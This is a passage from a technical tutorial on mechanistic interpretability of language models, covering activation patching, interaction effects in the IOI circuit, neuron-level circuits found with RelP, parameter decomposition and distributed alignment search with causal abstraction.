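These figures overstate the agreement. They cover all layers and tokens, including many where even a real patch has almost no effect, so two methods can correlate very highly just by agreeing on where the information is. Comparing the methods only where the real patch has a large effect would be more informative. The constructed patches also start from a real activation, so they keep everything about it that the theory fails to describe.

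More importantly, a simpler theory makes the same prediction. If the model had an unrelated direction for every combination of word and role, replacing the subject would again add a fixed difference. The tensor product theory differs in that "linguist" has the same vector $f$ whether it is the subject or the object. One could test this by training the encoder on sentences in which "linguist" is only the object, then using it to build a patch that makes "linguist" the subject. Zhang and McCoy report an exploratory test in which their encoder approximated activations for combinations left out of training. Patching in the encoder's approximations for such combinations would show whether the shared structure also accounts for the model's behaviour.

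### Positive and null results

Suppose that in the agreement task, denoising one neuron gives an average recovery of 0.4 over many pairs of prompts, and a placebo gives almost none. We can conclude that, on prompts like these, the neuron's activation differs between the two versions of the prompt in a way that influences the choice of verb.

We can't yet conclude that the neuron represents "plural subject", because it might respond to any plural noun. To check, we could keep the subject fixed and change another noun, comparing "The key to the cabinets" with "The key to the cabinet". If the neuron's activation changes as much as it did when the subject changed, the label is too narrow. The label might also hold only for short sentences or certain nouns, which we could test with new prompts.

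A null result shows only that changing this activation, at this layer and token, between these two values had little effect on this metric. The component may still be essential to the task. For example, suppose a model completes "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Germany" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" with "America". Any component that detects that the answer should be a country has the same activation in both prompts, so patching it does nothing.

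A patch may also have no effect because other components compensate for the change, because the patched component works only together with another, or because the information has already moved elsewhere. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that a model might read its chain of thought in early layers and store the result at other tokens. Patching the reasoning tokens in a later layer would then have no effect, even though the reasoning had influenced the answer.

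A null result is more convincing if it holds for both noising and denoising, for several kinds of counterfactual, and at every layer and token where the information could be. The experiment also needs a positive control. Replacing the whole residual stream at every token of one layer with its clean values should give a recovery of exactly 1, because everything after that layer then receives the same input as in the clean run. If it doesn't, the code has a mistake and the null results can't be trusted.

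## Patching and removing whole groups

A claim about a group of neurons should be tested on the whole group at once. Patching the neurons one at a time and adding up the effects can overestimate or underestimate the group's importance.

### Why single effects do not add up

Suppose a model's output is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, and depends on only two components, A and B. The output stays at 1 in an OR arrangement if at least one component has its clean activation, and in an AND arrangement only if both do. The table shows how far the output falls when a researcher noises the components by replacing their activations in the clean run with their counterfactual ones.

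| | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Noising A | 0 | 1 |
| Noising B | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the single effects | 0 | 2 |
| Noising both | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction (joint effect minus the sum) | +1 | −1 |

In the OR case, someone who noised one component at a time would conclude that neither matters. In the AND case, noising either component removes the whole output, so the two separate effects add up to twice the output. Denoising has the opposite problem, because restoring the clean A alone recovers the output in the OR case and does nothing in the AND case.

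Testing pairs doesn't solve the problem. If any one of three components is enough, noising one or two of them changes nothing, and only noising all three removes the output. In general, the effect $E$ of noising a group is the sum of the single effects plus an interaction $I$ for every subset of two or more members:

$$E_{ABC}=E_A+E_B+E_C+I_{AB}+I_{AC}+I_{BC}+I_{ABC}$$

A group of $k$ components has $2^k-k-1$ interactions, which is 4 for three components and about 67 million for 26.

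### What noising measures

Interactions also affect patches on a single component, because the rest of the model acts as a second component that changes between the two prompts. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) worked out the consequences for transformers in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. Every transformer component has a bypass, because the residual stream carries the output of earlier layers past it. For an attention head, the bypass also includes the other heads in its layer.

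Write $Y(p,m)$ for the output when the model runs on prompt $p$ and the component has its activation from prompt $m$, with 1 for clean and 0 for counterfactual. The two kinds of patch then measure

$$\text{denoising}=Y(0,1)-Y(0,0),\qquad \text{noising}=Y(1,1)-Y(1,0)$$

Denoising gives what statisticians call the pure indirect effect, the effect that passes through the component alone. Noising gives the pure indirect effect plus an interaction:

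$$\text{noising}=\text{denoising}+\big[Y(1,1)-Y(1,0)-Y(0,1)+Y(0,0)\big]$$

The term in brackets measures how much the component's effect changes when the rest of the model switches from the counterfactual prompt to the clean one. It is −1 for OR and +1 for AND. These signs are the reverse of those in the table above because the table's interaction measures how A's effect changes when B switches from clean to counterfactual.

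How large the interaction is depends on how different the two prompts are. Suppose the output is the component's activation multiplied by a number that the bypass carries. If both are 1 in the counterfactual run and 3 in the clean run, denoising raises the output from 1 to 3 and noising lowers it from 9 to 3. The effects are 2 and 6, and the interaction is 4. If both rise only from 1 to 1.1, the effects are 0.10 and 0.11, and the interaction is 0.01. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general limit:

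$$|\text{interaction}|\ \le\ \lVert\delta_M\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert\,\max\lVert H\rVert$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two runs, $\delta_B$ is the change in the bypass, and $H$ measures the curvature of the later layers. If the later layers are linear over this range, the interaction is zero however far apart the prompts are. For six heads in GPT-2 Small, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to how far the team moved the patched activation from its clean value toward its counterfactual one.

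The team then ranked all of GPT-2 Small's attention heads, once by noising and once by denoising, and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

| Task | Counterfactual prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
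| Gender bias | The profession or pronoun changes | 0.603 |
| Completing a span of years with a later year | A substantially different prompt | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names, none repeated | 0.509 |

In larger models the last two tasks gave even lower values, down to 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 Medium and 0.10 for the years task in GPT-2 XL. The two IOI rows are the most informative comparison, because they share a task and a model and differ only in the counterfactual. The values 0.996 and 0.15 come from different tasks, models and counterfactuals. A rank correlation also gives every head equal weight, so heads with tiny effects could account for much of the disagreement.

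However, low interaction isn't always desirable. If the counterfactual swaps two names, one name still occurs twice, so patching reveals little about the heads that detect repetition. Noising with this counterfactual ranks all four of the circuit's induction heads outside the top 26, though one of them ranks second when the counterfactual has no repeated name. Test models compiled from hand-written programs mostly have no interactions, so success on them is weak evidence that a method can handle interactions.

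### The heads behind "Mary"

The IOI circuit is useful for studying groups because Wang and colleagues removed whole groups of heads as well as single ones when they mapped it. It contains 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads. Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the early heads detect that "John" appears twice. S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) move this information to the last token and turn the name movers' attention away from John, so the name movers copy "Mary".

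Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head's effect over 1,000 prompt pairs, using counterfactuals with three unrelated names. Each effect is a change in the logit difference, and a positive effect means the head's clean activation favours the right name.

| Heads | Number | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token, duplicate-token and induction | 9 | Detect the repeated name | Near zero | Positive |
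| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers away from it | −0.02 to 0.25 | Positive |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy the other name | Up to 2.58 | Negative |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the right name | −0.8 and −1.6 | Positive |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over when name movers fail | Varies | Mostly negative among those that resemble name movers |

The early heads have almost no effect under denoising, because a signal about repetition is useless in a run where the later heads have no repeated name to act on. All nine of these heads rank in the top 26 by noising, but only one does by denoising.

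Noising understates the importance of a different part of the circuit. Denoising the strongest name mover, head 9 in layer 9, raises the logit difference by 2.58, but noising it lowers the difference by only 0.29. The head ranks first by denoising and twelfth by noising. Four backup heads that behave much like name movers fall from places 4–12 in the denoising ranking to places 15–128 in the noising ranking. Anyone who built a circuit from the top of the noising list could easily leave them out.

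### Backups that are not all backups

Redundancy would explain these drops. If several heads supply "Mary", removing one from a clean run has little effect, just as in the OR arrangement. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by noising all the name movers together and then measuring each backup head again.

Three of the four backups that resemble name movers had practically the same effect as before, changing by at most 0.02. They interacted negatively with the rest of the model but were not compensating for the name movers. Some other backup heads did compensate. The effect of head 2 in layer 10 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 2 in layer 11 switched from hurting the right answer (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24).

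A negative interaction for a single head is therefore poor evidence that the head is a backup. Testing this requires removing the heads it is supposed to replace and checking whether its own effect grows. Wang and colleagues had found the backups this way, but they removed heads by replacing their activations with averages, and they measured only each head's direct effect on the output. The two studies could disagree about a head without either being wrong.

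The same kind of test can identify heads that work in series. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an early head had negative joint interactions, as in the AND arrangement. Once one head in a pair had its counterfactual activation, noising the other had less effect. The harm done by the negative name movers also depended on S-inhibition. Noising one S-inhibition head (head 6 in layer 8) roughly halved the harm from each.

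### Removing everything hurts less than removing the circuit

Noising the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, while noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Noising the 26 heads had the larger effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual sentences don't explain the result.

The explanation is an interaction between the circuit and the other 118 heads. With the circuit intact, noising those heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so they were helping. With the circuit already noised, noising them raised the logit difference by 1.08, so they were now pushing the model towards the wrong name. The accounts balance once the interaction of −2.52 is included:

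$$4.75+1.44-2.52\approx3.68$$

A component can therefore help or harm depending on which other components are working, so a statement such as "these 118 heads contribute 1.44" is true only when the circuit is intact.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Researchers usually judge a circuit by two numbers. Let $m(S)$ be the average logit difference when only the components in $S$ work normally and everything else is at its ablated value. Let $C$ be the circuit, $\overline{C}$ everything outside it, and $\varnothing$ the case in which nothing works normally. Arora and colleagues use the following definitions, which come from earlier work on circuits:

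$$\text{faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{model})-m(\varnothing)}$$

$$\text{completeness}(C)=\frac{m(\overline{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{model})-m(\varnothing)}$$

Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit is removed, and it should be 1. Completeness is the share that remains when only the circuit is removed, and it should be 0, despite its name.

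The two-component examples show why both faithfulness and completeness are needed. Suppose a proposed circuit contains only A. In the OR arrangement, A is enough to produce the output, so faithfulness is a perfect 1. But B produces the output equally well without A, so completeness is also 1, the worst possible score. In the AND arrangement, removing A destroys the output, so completeness is a perfect 0. But A can't produce the output without B, so faithfulness is also 0.

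Both scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. With the effects measured above, the IOI circuit has a faithfulness of $(3.68-1.44)/3.68\approx0.61$ and a completeness of $(3.68-4.75)/3.68\approx-0.29$. Wang and colleagues would report different scores, because the choice of replacement activation changes all three terms. Some studies define faithfulness as a difference instead. Vaidyanathan and colleagues subtract the circuit's performance from the model's, so under their definition a perfect score is 0 and this circuit scores 1.44.

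### A circuit made of neurons

Attention heads are large units, and a single head may do several jobs. Arora and colleagues built circuits from MLP neurons instead and tested them on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four sentence patterns, from simple ones such as "The parents are" to ones with a distracting noun, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". For each pattern, they scored components on 300 pairs of prompts, kept the $k$ highest-scoring, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 other pairs. They ablated each component by setting it to its mean value.

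The comparison covered MLP neuron activations, MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, as well as SAE features for the last three. Neuron activations needed far fewer units than MLP outputs, but still somewhat more than SAE features when units were scored with integrated gradients, the method common in earlier work. Integrated gradients improves on attribution patching by averaging the slope over several points between the counterfactual and clean activations. Arora and colleagues used ten points, which required ten backward passes, and the result can still be noisy in a deep model.

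RelP (relevance patching) needs only one backward pass. Like attribution patching, it multiplies the change in an activation by a slope:

$$\text{score}=(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{counterfactual}})\cdot\frac{\partial M_{\text{simplified}}}{\partial a}$$

RelP takes the slope from a simplified version of the model that fixes the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step, and part of the MLP's nonlinear function at their values for the current input. In Llama, that function is $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from attribution patching, and RelP fixes the factor $\sigma(x)$.

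This helps, for example, when a neuron has $x=-1.28$. The function reaches its minimum value of −0.28 there, so its true slope is zero, and ordinary gradients assign no credit to anything that contributed to $x$. With $\sigma(x)$ fixed at 0.22, the slope is 0.22, and multiplying it by $x$ recovers the full −0.28.

Gated MLPs raise a separate difficulty because they multiply two numbers. If the numbers are 2 and 3, multiplying each number's slope by its value gives each a credit of 6, for a total of 12, although the product is 6. RelP halves the slopes, so each number gets a credit of 3 and the total is 6. These simplifications affect only the scores. Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

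RelP made the neuron circuits as compact as the SAE circuits. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and with the 200 mentioned earlier, both faithfulness and completeness were nearly perfect. This is a very small fraction of the model's more than 450,000 MLP neurons, especially since the circuit counts treat one neuron at two tokens as two units. RelP also improved the circuits built from MLP outputs and from the residual stream's coordinates, but made little or no difference to those built from SAE features.

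The method ranks neurons one at a time, so it could miss backup neurons. The completeness result matters because a strong set of backups would have kept the agreement partly intact after the circuit was ablated. Near-zero completeness makes such a set unlikely for these sentences.

But the 200 neurons don't handle agreement by themselves. The test ablated only MLP neurons, so the attention heads still worked and could carry the subject's number to the verb. The test sentences also followed the same patterns as the sentences used for scoring. When the team selected connections as well as neurons, keeping just over 80 per cent of the behaviour took about 100,000 connections among the top 1,000 neurons, which is too many for a person to read in a diagram, though a list of 200 neurons is readable.

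Few of the behaviours that interest researchers have matched pairs of prompts, so the team repeated the experiment without counterfactual prompts and scored each neuron by comparing its activation with zero. Circuits made of neurons were still much smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, and RelP still beat integrated gradients.

### From Dallas to Austin

The unpaired version produced the circuit described earlier for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer, the model has to go from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5 per cent of the combined score of the model's five most likely next tokens. They used automatically generated descriptions to sort 23 of the 257 neurons they kept into the six groups shown in the table.

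| Group | Neurons | Examples from the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | |
| Say a capital | 4 | "Capital" appears in every description |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

The labels fit the groups better than they fit the individual neurons. A neuron that responds mainly to Houston could be part of the "Dallas" group, and one for words ending in "un" might help to produce "Austin", but neither would justify the group's label on its own.

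The team tested each group by multiplying all its neurons' activations by the same factor, between −4 and 4. Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. For example, suppressing "Texas" changed the answer to another state's capital.

The choice of factor weakens this evidence somewhat. A factor of −4 flips an activation's sign and quadruples its size, which may never happen on real text. The team also picked a suitable factor for each group. The kind of error is stronger evidence than the fact that errors occurred, because general damage is unlikely to make the model name another state's capital. Steering same-sized sets of other high-scoring neurons by the same factors would show how often such specific errors arise by chance.

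The team also steered a single neuron from the "say a capital" group on a dataset of 50 such questions. The neuron is described as responding to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. They varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value, which switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This supports the idea that the model computes the state first and then its capital.

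The group analysis leaves 234 of the 257 neurons unexplained. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret, and that grouping them by hand doesn't scale.

### Looking for groups in the weights

Heads, neurons and SAE features are all units that a researcher chooses before looking for a circuit. Parameter decomposition tries to find the units in the model's weights. The idea is to split each weight matrix $W$ into many simple parts:

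$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^\top+\Delta$$

Each part reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$. For an input $x$, it contributes $(v_c\cdot x)\,u_c$. A part might read whether a word refers to a woman and write a direction that makes "her" a more likely output. The remainder $\Delta$ is what the parts don't capture, and training keeps it small. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle features in superposition.

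A matrix has endless decompositions of this kind, and most of them mean nothing. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four requirements:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
- Each input needs as few parts as possible.
- Removing any combination of the other parts, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

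A second network estimates each part's importance $g_c$ at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method multiplies each part by a factor $m_c$ that can take any value from $g_c$ to 1, so a part with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while a part with an importance of 0 can be set anywhere from 0 to full strength. Training penalizes high importance values and any changes these factors cause in the model's output.

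The requirement about combinations is much stricter than requiring only that the model work when all the unimportant parts are removed at once. Suppose one part adds 5 to the score for "Mary" and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both would seem unimportant in a test that only removes them together, even though removing either one alone changes the score by 5.

The requirement also rules out decompositions that amount to lookup tables. Such a decomposition would have a separate part for every sentence in the training data, each producing the right output for its own sentence. It would pass if the other parts were always off, but its output would be badly wrong if they were switched on at random strengths.

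Checking every combination is impossible because 1,000 unimportant parts have $2^{1000}$ on–off settings. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore try some random factors and also use an optimization procedure, called an adversary, to search for the factors that do the most damage. The adversary gives the method its name, adversarial parameter decomposition.

### What the parts do in a small model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They provided 38,912 parts for its 24 weight matrices. The method used just under 10,000 of them, and an average of 205 were important at each token. In a separate test, providing eight times as many parts hardly changed the number it used, so the method seems to avoid the feature splitting that affects SAEs.

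Many parts have recognisable roles, and those in attention layers usually span several heads. One pair of these parts makes the model attend to recent tokens. The pair acts most strongly in the head that researchers would label a "previous-token head", but it also acts through other heads in the layer, so researchers who patched only that head would find only part of the mechanism.

In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Researchers searched for the parts needed for this prediction in two ways. In one search, they required only that the model work with all the other parts off, and they found a circuit of six parts along two paths. One path starts from "princess" and carries the information that the word is female to the next token. The other starts from the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. These six parts alone gave "her" a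 probability of 0.895, higher than in the complete model.

When the adversary could switch the other parts partly back on, the same circuit gave "her" a probability below 0.0005. The six parts are enough to produce the word, but other parts favour other words, and the circuit leaves out whatever normally counteracts them. Requiring robustness against the adversary produced a circuit of 150 parts, which gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under attack and had the same two strongest paths.

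By the usual measure of faithfulness, the six-part circuit would look excellent. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same weakness, since the usual tests remove everything outside the circuit at once. That seems plausible, but failing against an adversary doesn't prove that a circuit is wrong, because the adversary can combine many tiny effects in ways that would never occur on real text. Bushnaq and colleagues discuss this problem and have no settled answer to how much robustness a good decomposition needs.

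Their own decomposition withstands only a limited amount of adversarial optimization. After 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83. After 160 steps, it was 25, and the predictions had nothing in common with the original ones. Even with random factors, the reconstructed model predicted text only as well as the original had after about 27 per cent of its training.

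As a practical test, the team edited a part of the model that is important at the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They replaced its write direction so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", making a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. Fine-tuning on only ten examples had fewer side effects than the edit close to the emoticons, but more in the rest of the data. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this case because the model has parts used almost only for emoticons, so one shouldn't expect most edits to be as easy.

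### Reaching larger models

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computation. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduce it by looking only for the parts that the model needs for a chosen set of inputs, and leave everything else in the remainder $\Delta$. They recovered the parts that the four-layer model uses for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, with about 7 per cent of the computation of the full decomposition.

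They also applied this version to a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside the embeddings. They targeted two lines of Python code that the model had memorised. It completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". The method found 248 parts. Removing the parts specific to either line erased that line's completion and hardly affected other text. The team then swapped the write directions within two pairs of parts, after which the model completed each line with the other's abbreviation. This is strong evidence that the parts have the roles the team gave them, because training had rewarded the parts for being removable but not for being swappable.

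Backup parts remain a problem for the whole approach. If either of two parts is enough to produce an output, the method can meet all its requirements by marking one as important and the other as unimportant. Favouring fewer parts encourages this result. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that redundant mechanisms may get lost in this way, and that the danger may be greater in their version, where the remainder can absorb them.

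In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) use a different method for larger models. They train each part together with an SAE-style feature of the model's activations, and the part is on only when that feature is active. The parts have to reproduce the output of their own weight matrix rather than that of the whole model, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers.

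They compared this method with the adversarial one on a single matrix in each of three models. A language model was given four texts on which one part was active and a fifth on which a different part was active, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be correct 20 per cent of the time.

| Model | Cao and colleagues' method | Adversarial decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 68% | 37% |
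| Gemma 2 2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57% | 22% |

The adversarial method did no better than guessing on Gemma and hardly better on Qwen. Another team invented it and might have tuned it better, but Cao and colleagues got much the same result on the larger models when they used a more generous definition of when its parts are active.

They also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 Small and found parts of the IOI circuit without giving the method any information about the task. One part in a duplicate-token head and one in an induction head feed an S-inhibition head, as expected from Wang and colleagues' account. Deleting two parts of that S-inhibition head's weights largely suppressed its characteristic attention pattern.

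The odd-one-out test measures whether the texts that activate a part have something in common, not whether the rest of the decomposition is safe to ignore. Cao and colleagues left out the requirement about removing parts in any combination because adding it had mixed or negative effects on their scores. Their training switches off all the inactive parts at once, so two parts that cancel each other could both count as inactive, even though removing either one alone would change the output.

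## Searching for a subspace to patch

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose a group and then patched it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) reverses the order. A researcher first specifies how patching the right group should change the output, based on an algorithm that the network might be carrying out. An optimizer then searches a layer for a subspace that has this effect when patched. A theory called causal abstraction defines what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm.

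### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction compares a network with an algorithm that has a few named variables. The researcher matches each variable with a part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable always affects the algorithm's answer in the same way that making the corresponding change to the matching part affects the network's answer.

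Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, work through a network with four inputs, each 0 or 1. It answers "yes" if both the first two inputs and the last two inputs match, or if neither pair matches. A natural algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for the second pair, and a final step that compares them. In the network, two neurons correspond to the first variable:

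$$\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad \text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$$

Both neurons are 0 if the inputs match, and one is 1 and the other 0 if they differ, so the variable is true exactly when the two activations are equal.

We test the match with a base input, whose run we change, and a source input, which supplies the new value. For the base 0, 0, 1, 1, the answer is "yes". In the source 1, 0, 1, 1, the two numbers in the first pair differ. Copying the source's value of the first variable into the algorithm's base run changes the answer to "no", and copying both neurons does the same in the network. Copying only the second neuron would change nothing, because it is 0 in both runs.

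Real networks rarely pass every such test, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps on which the two answers agree:

$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[N(b,s)=A(b,s)\big]$$

$D$ is a set of pairs of a base $b$ and a source $s$. $N(b,s)$ is the network's answer on $b$ when the chosen part is set to its activation on $s$, and $A(b,s)$ is the algorithm's answer on $b$ when the variable is set to its value on $s$. The bracket is 1 if the two answers are equal and 0 otherwise.

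### An example with two neurons

The neurons may be the wrong parts to swap. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network that computes "$p$ and $q$". It has two neurons and no nonlinear function in the hidden layer:

$$h_1=0.94\,p-0.34\,q,\qquad h_2=0.34\,p+0.94\,q$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1+h_2$ is above 1.8.

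| $p$ | $q$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
| 0 | 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | False |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

Suppose we match $p$ with the first neuron. Take the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Swapping $p$ in the algorithm gives "1 and 1", which is true, but swapping the neuron gives $0.60+0.94=1.54$, which counts as false. This is the only failure among the 16 possible pairs of base and source, so the IIA is 0.94. A swap that did nothing would score 0.75, because the algorithm's answer doesn't change on 12 of the 16 pairs. An IIA is therefore hard to judge without knowing how often the answer should change.

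The weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. If we rotate the activations back, the first coordinate is $p$ and the second is $q$. In the original coordinates, $p$ lies along the direction $(0.94,\ 0.34)$. Swapping only the part of the activation along this direction changes the base activation from $(-0.34,\ 0.94)$ to $(0.60,\ 1.28)$, and the answer becomes "true". All 16 swaps now agree with the algorithm, so the IIA is 1.

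However, any direction between about 14 and 23 degrees from the first neuron's axis also passes all 16 tests, because the score depends only on which side of 1.8 the sum falls. A perfect IIA therefore doesn't determine a unique direction, even in two dimensions.

### The search

DAS finds the rotation by gradient descent:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer, and a number of dimensions $k$. In a language model, also choose a token.
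2. Collect pairs of base and source inputs, and use the algorithm to compute the counterfactual answer for each pair.
3. Run the network on both inputs and rotate the two activation vectors. Copy the first $k$ coordinates from source to base, rotate back, and let the later layers finish the computation.
4. Adjust the rotation to make the counterfactual answer more probable, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.
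5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 over many pairs, then measure the IIA on pairs that were not part of the training set.

If $R$ is the rotation and $P$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero, the new activation is

$$h'=R^\top\big[(I-P)\,R\,h_b+P\,R\,h_s\big]$$

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this as activation patching in a transformed basis. Several variables can each have their own coordinates. The researcher normally has to try different values of $k$, but a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns a mask that sets how many coordinates to swap.

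Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network trained on a version of the matching task above, with random vectors as the objects to compare. Guessing would give an IIA of about 0.50. In the first layer, a search over groups of neighbouring neurons reached 0.60 for the algorithm with two matching variables. DAS reached 1.00 in a layer of 16 neurons. In the third layer, DAS did little better than guessing. These are the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs, so they may be somewhat too high.

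A subspace that seems to hold "the first two objects match" might hold only the objects themselves, because replacing both objects would also replace the relation between them. To check this, the team searched inside the subspace for a smaller one that held the identity of the first object. The IIA was only about 0.51, so the network seems to represent the match separately from the objects.

The same check gave a different result for BERT, a Google language model that the team had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences in each pair differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a 256-dimensional subspace with an IIA of 1.00 for whether one word entails the other. But a smaller subspace inside it acted as the identity of a single word, with an IIA of 0.98. The large subspace apparently stored the two words, from which a later layer could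 compute their relation, so the entailment label was wrong despite the perfect score.

The size of the search is another reason for caution. Choosing a 256-dimensional subspace of BERT's 768 dimensions means setting about 131,000 numbers. When Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, IIA did not improve in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. With enough random directions to choose from, the search can find some that happen to steer the output.

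### Any algorithm, any network

A rotation is only one kind of invertible map, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it. If a model encodes a variable in a more tangled way, a non-linear map might untangle it. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test becomes empty if every invertible map is allowed. For any algorithm that solves a task and any network that solves the same task, some map gives a perfect alignment. The theorem has five conditions:

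- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- At every layer, some activations would make the network give each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable a coordinate of its own, in the right order, with at least one to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions are the strongest. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers almost surely meet the second before training, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in principle for models with large vocabularies, though in practice nearly every token seems reachable.

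The proof builds the map in two parts. The first part covers activations from ordinary runs. Each of these activations corresponds to only one input, so the map can give every input a code number and encode that number in every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the input and so determines the value of every variable.

The second part of the proof deals with activations that swaps create. In the "$p$ and $q$" network, swapping $p$ from (1, 1) into (0, 1) leaves one coordinate with the code for (1, 1) and another with the code for (0, 1). No ordinary run produces this mixture, so the reversed map can send it to any unused activation. The proof uses one that makes the network answer "true", because that is the algorithm's answer, and it handles every other mixture the same way. There are always enough unused activations, because there are only countably many mixtures but uncountably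 many activations that produce each answer.

The map is in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, so the network only has to be able to produce each answer, and how it computes "$p$ and $q$" itself doesn't matter. A perfect score under such a map gives no information about where the network represents $p$. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself locate each variable.

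### Aligning networks that cannot do the task

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity and measured their IIA on held-out pairs. The simplest maps used single neurons, the next used rotations, and the most complex used reversible neural networks, in which every step can be undone exactly.

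On the matching task, rotations reproduced the earlier pattern, with a large drop in IIA in the third layer. The non-linear maps had nearly perfect IIA in every layer, so the conclusion that the variables are in the early layers depended on the choice of map. Even on untrained networks, the most complex map reached an IIA above 0.80.

They then studied indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. In "John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the names so far are in the order ABA, so the missing name is B, which completes ABAB. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size, although those models can't do the task.

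The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect IIA both before and throughout training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect IIA only as training went on, and rotations came close to one only in the fully trained model. This suggests that training makes the variable easier to extract, which the eight-layer map's IIA alone could not show.

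For one algorithm, which copies the first object in the matching task, the IIA stayed near 0.50 even with the non-linear maps. Further experiments suggested that the map was too small to extract the object's identity. The power of the map can therefore account for a low IIA as well as a high one.

### Many explanations of one small network

More than one explanation can fit a network even without flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is small enough that they could check a very large number of explanations one by one.

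The researchers first looked for circuits that still computed XOR after they deleted the rest of the network, then tried to interpret each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate such as AND or OR. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for sets of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables.

| What they looked for | Test | Number found |
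|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Every answer is right with the rest deleted | 85 |
| Readings of those circuits as logic gates | The gates fit the activations on all inputs | 45,543 |
| Matches between neurons and either algorithm | IIA of 1 | 159 |

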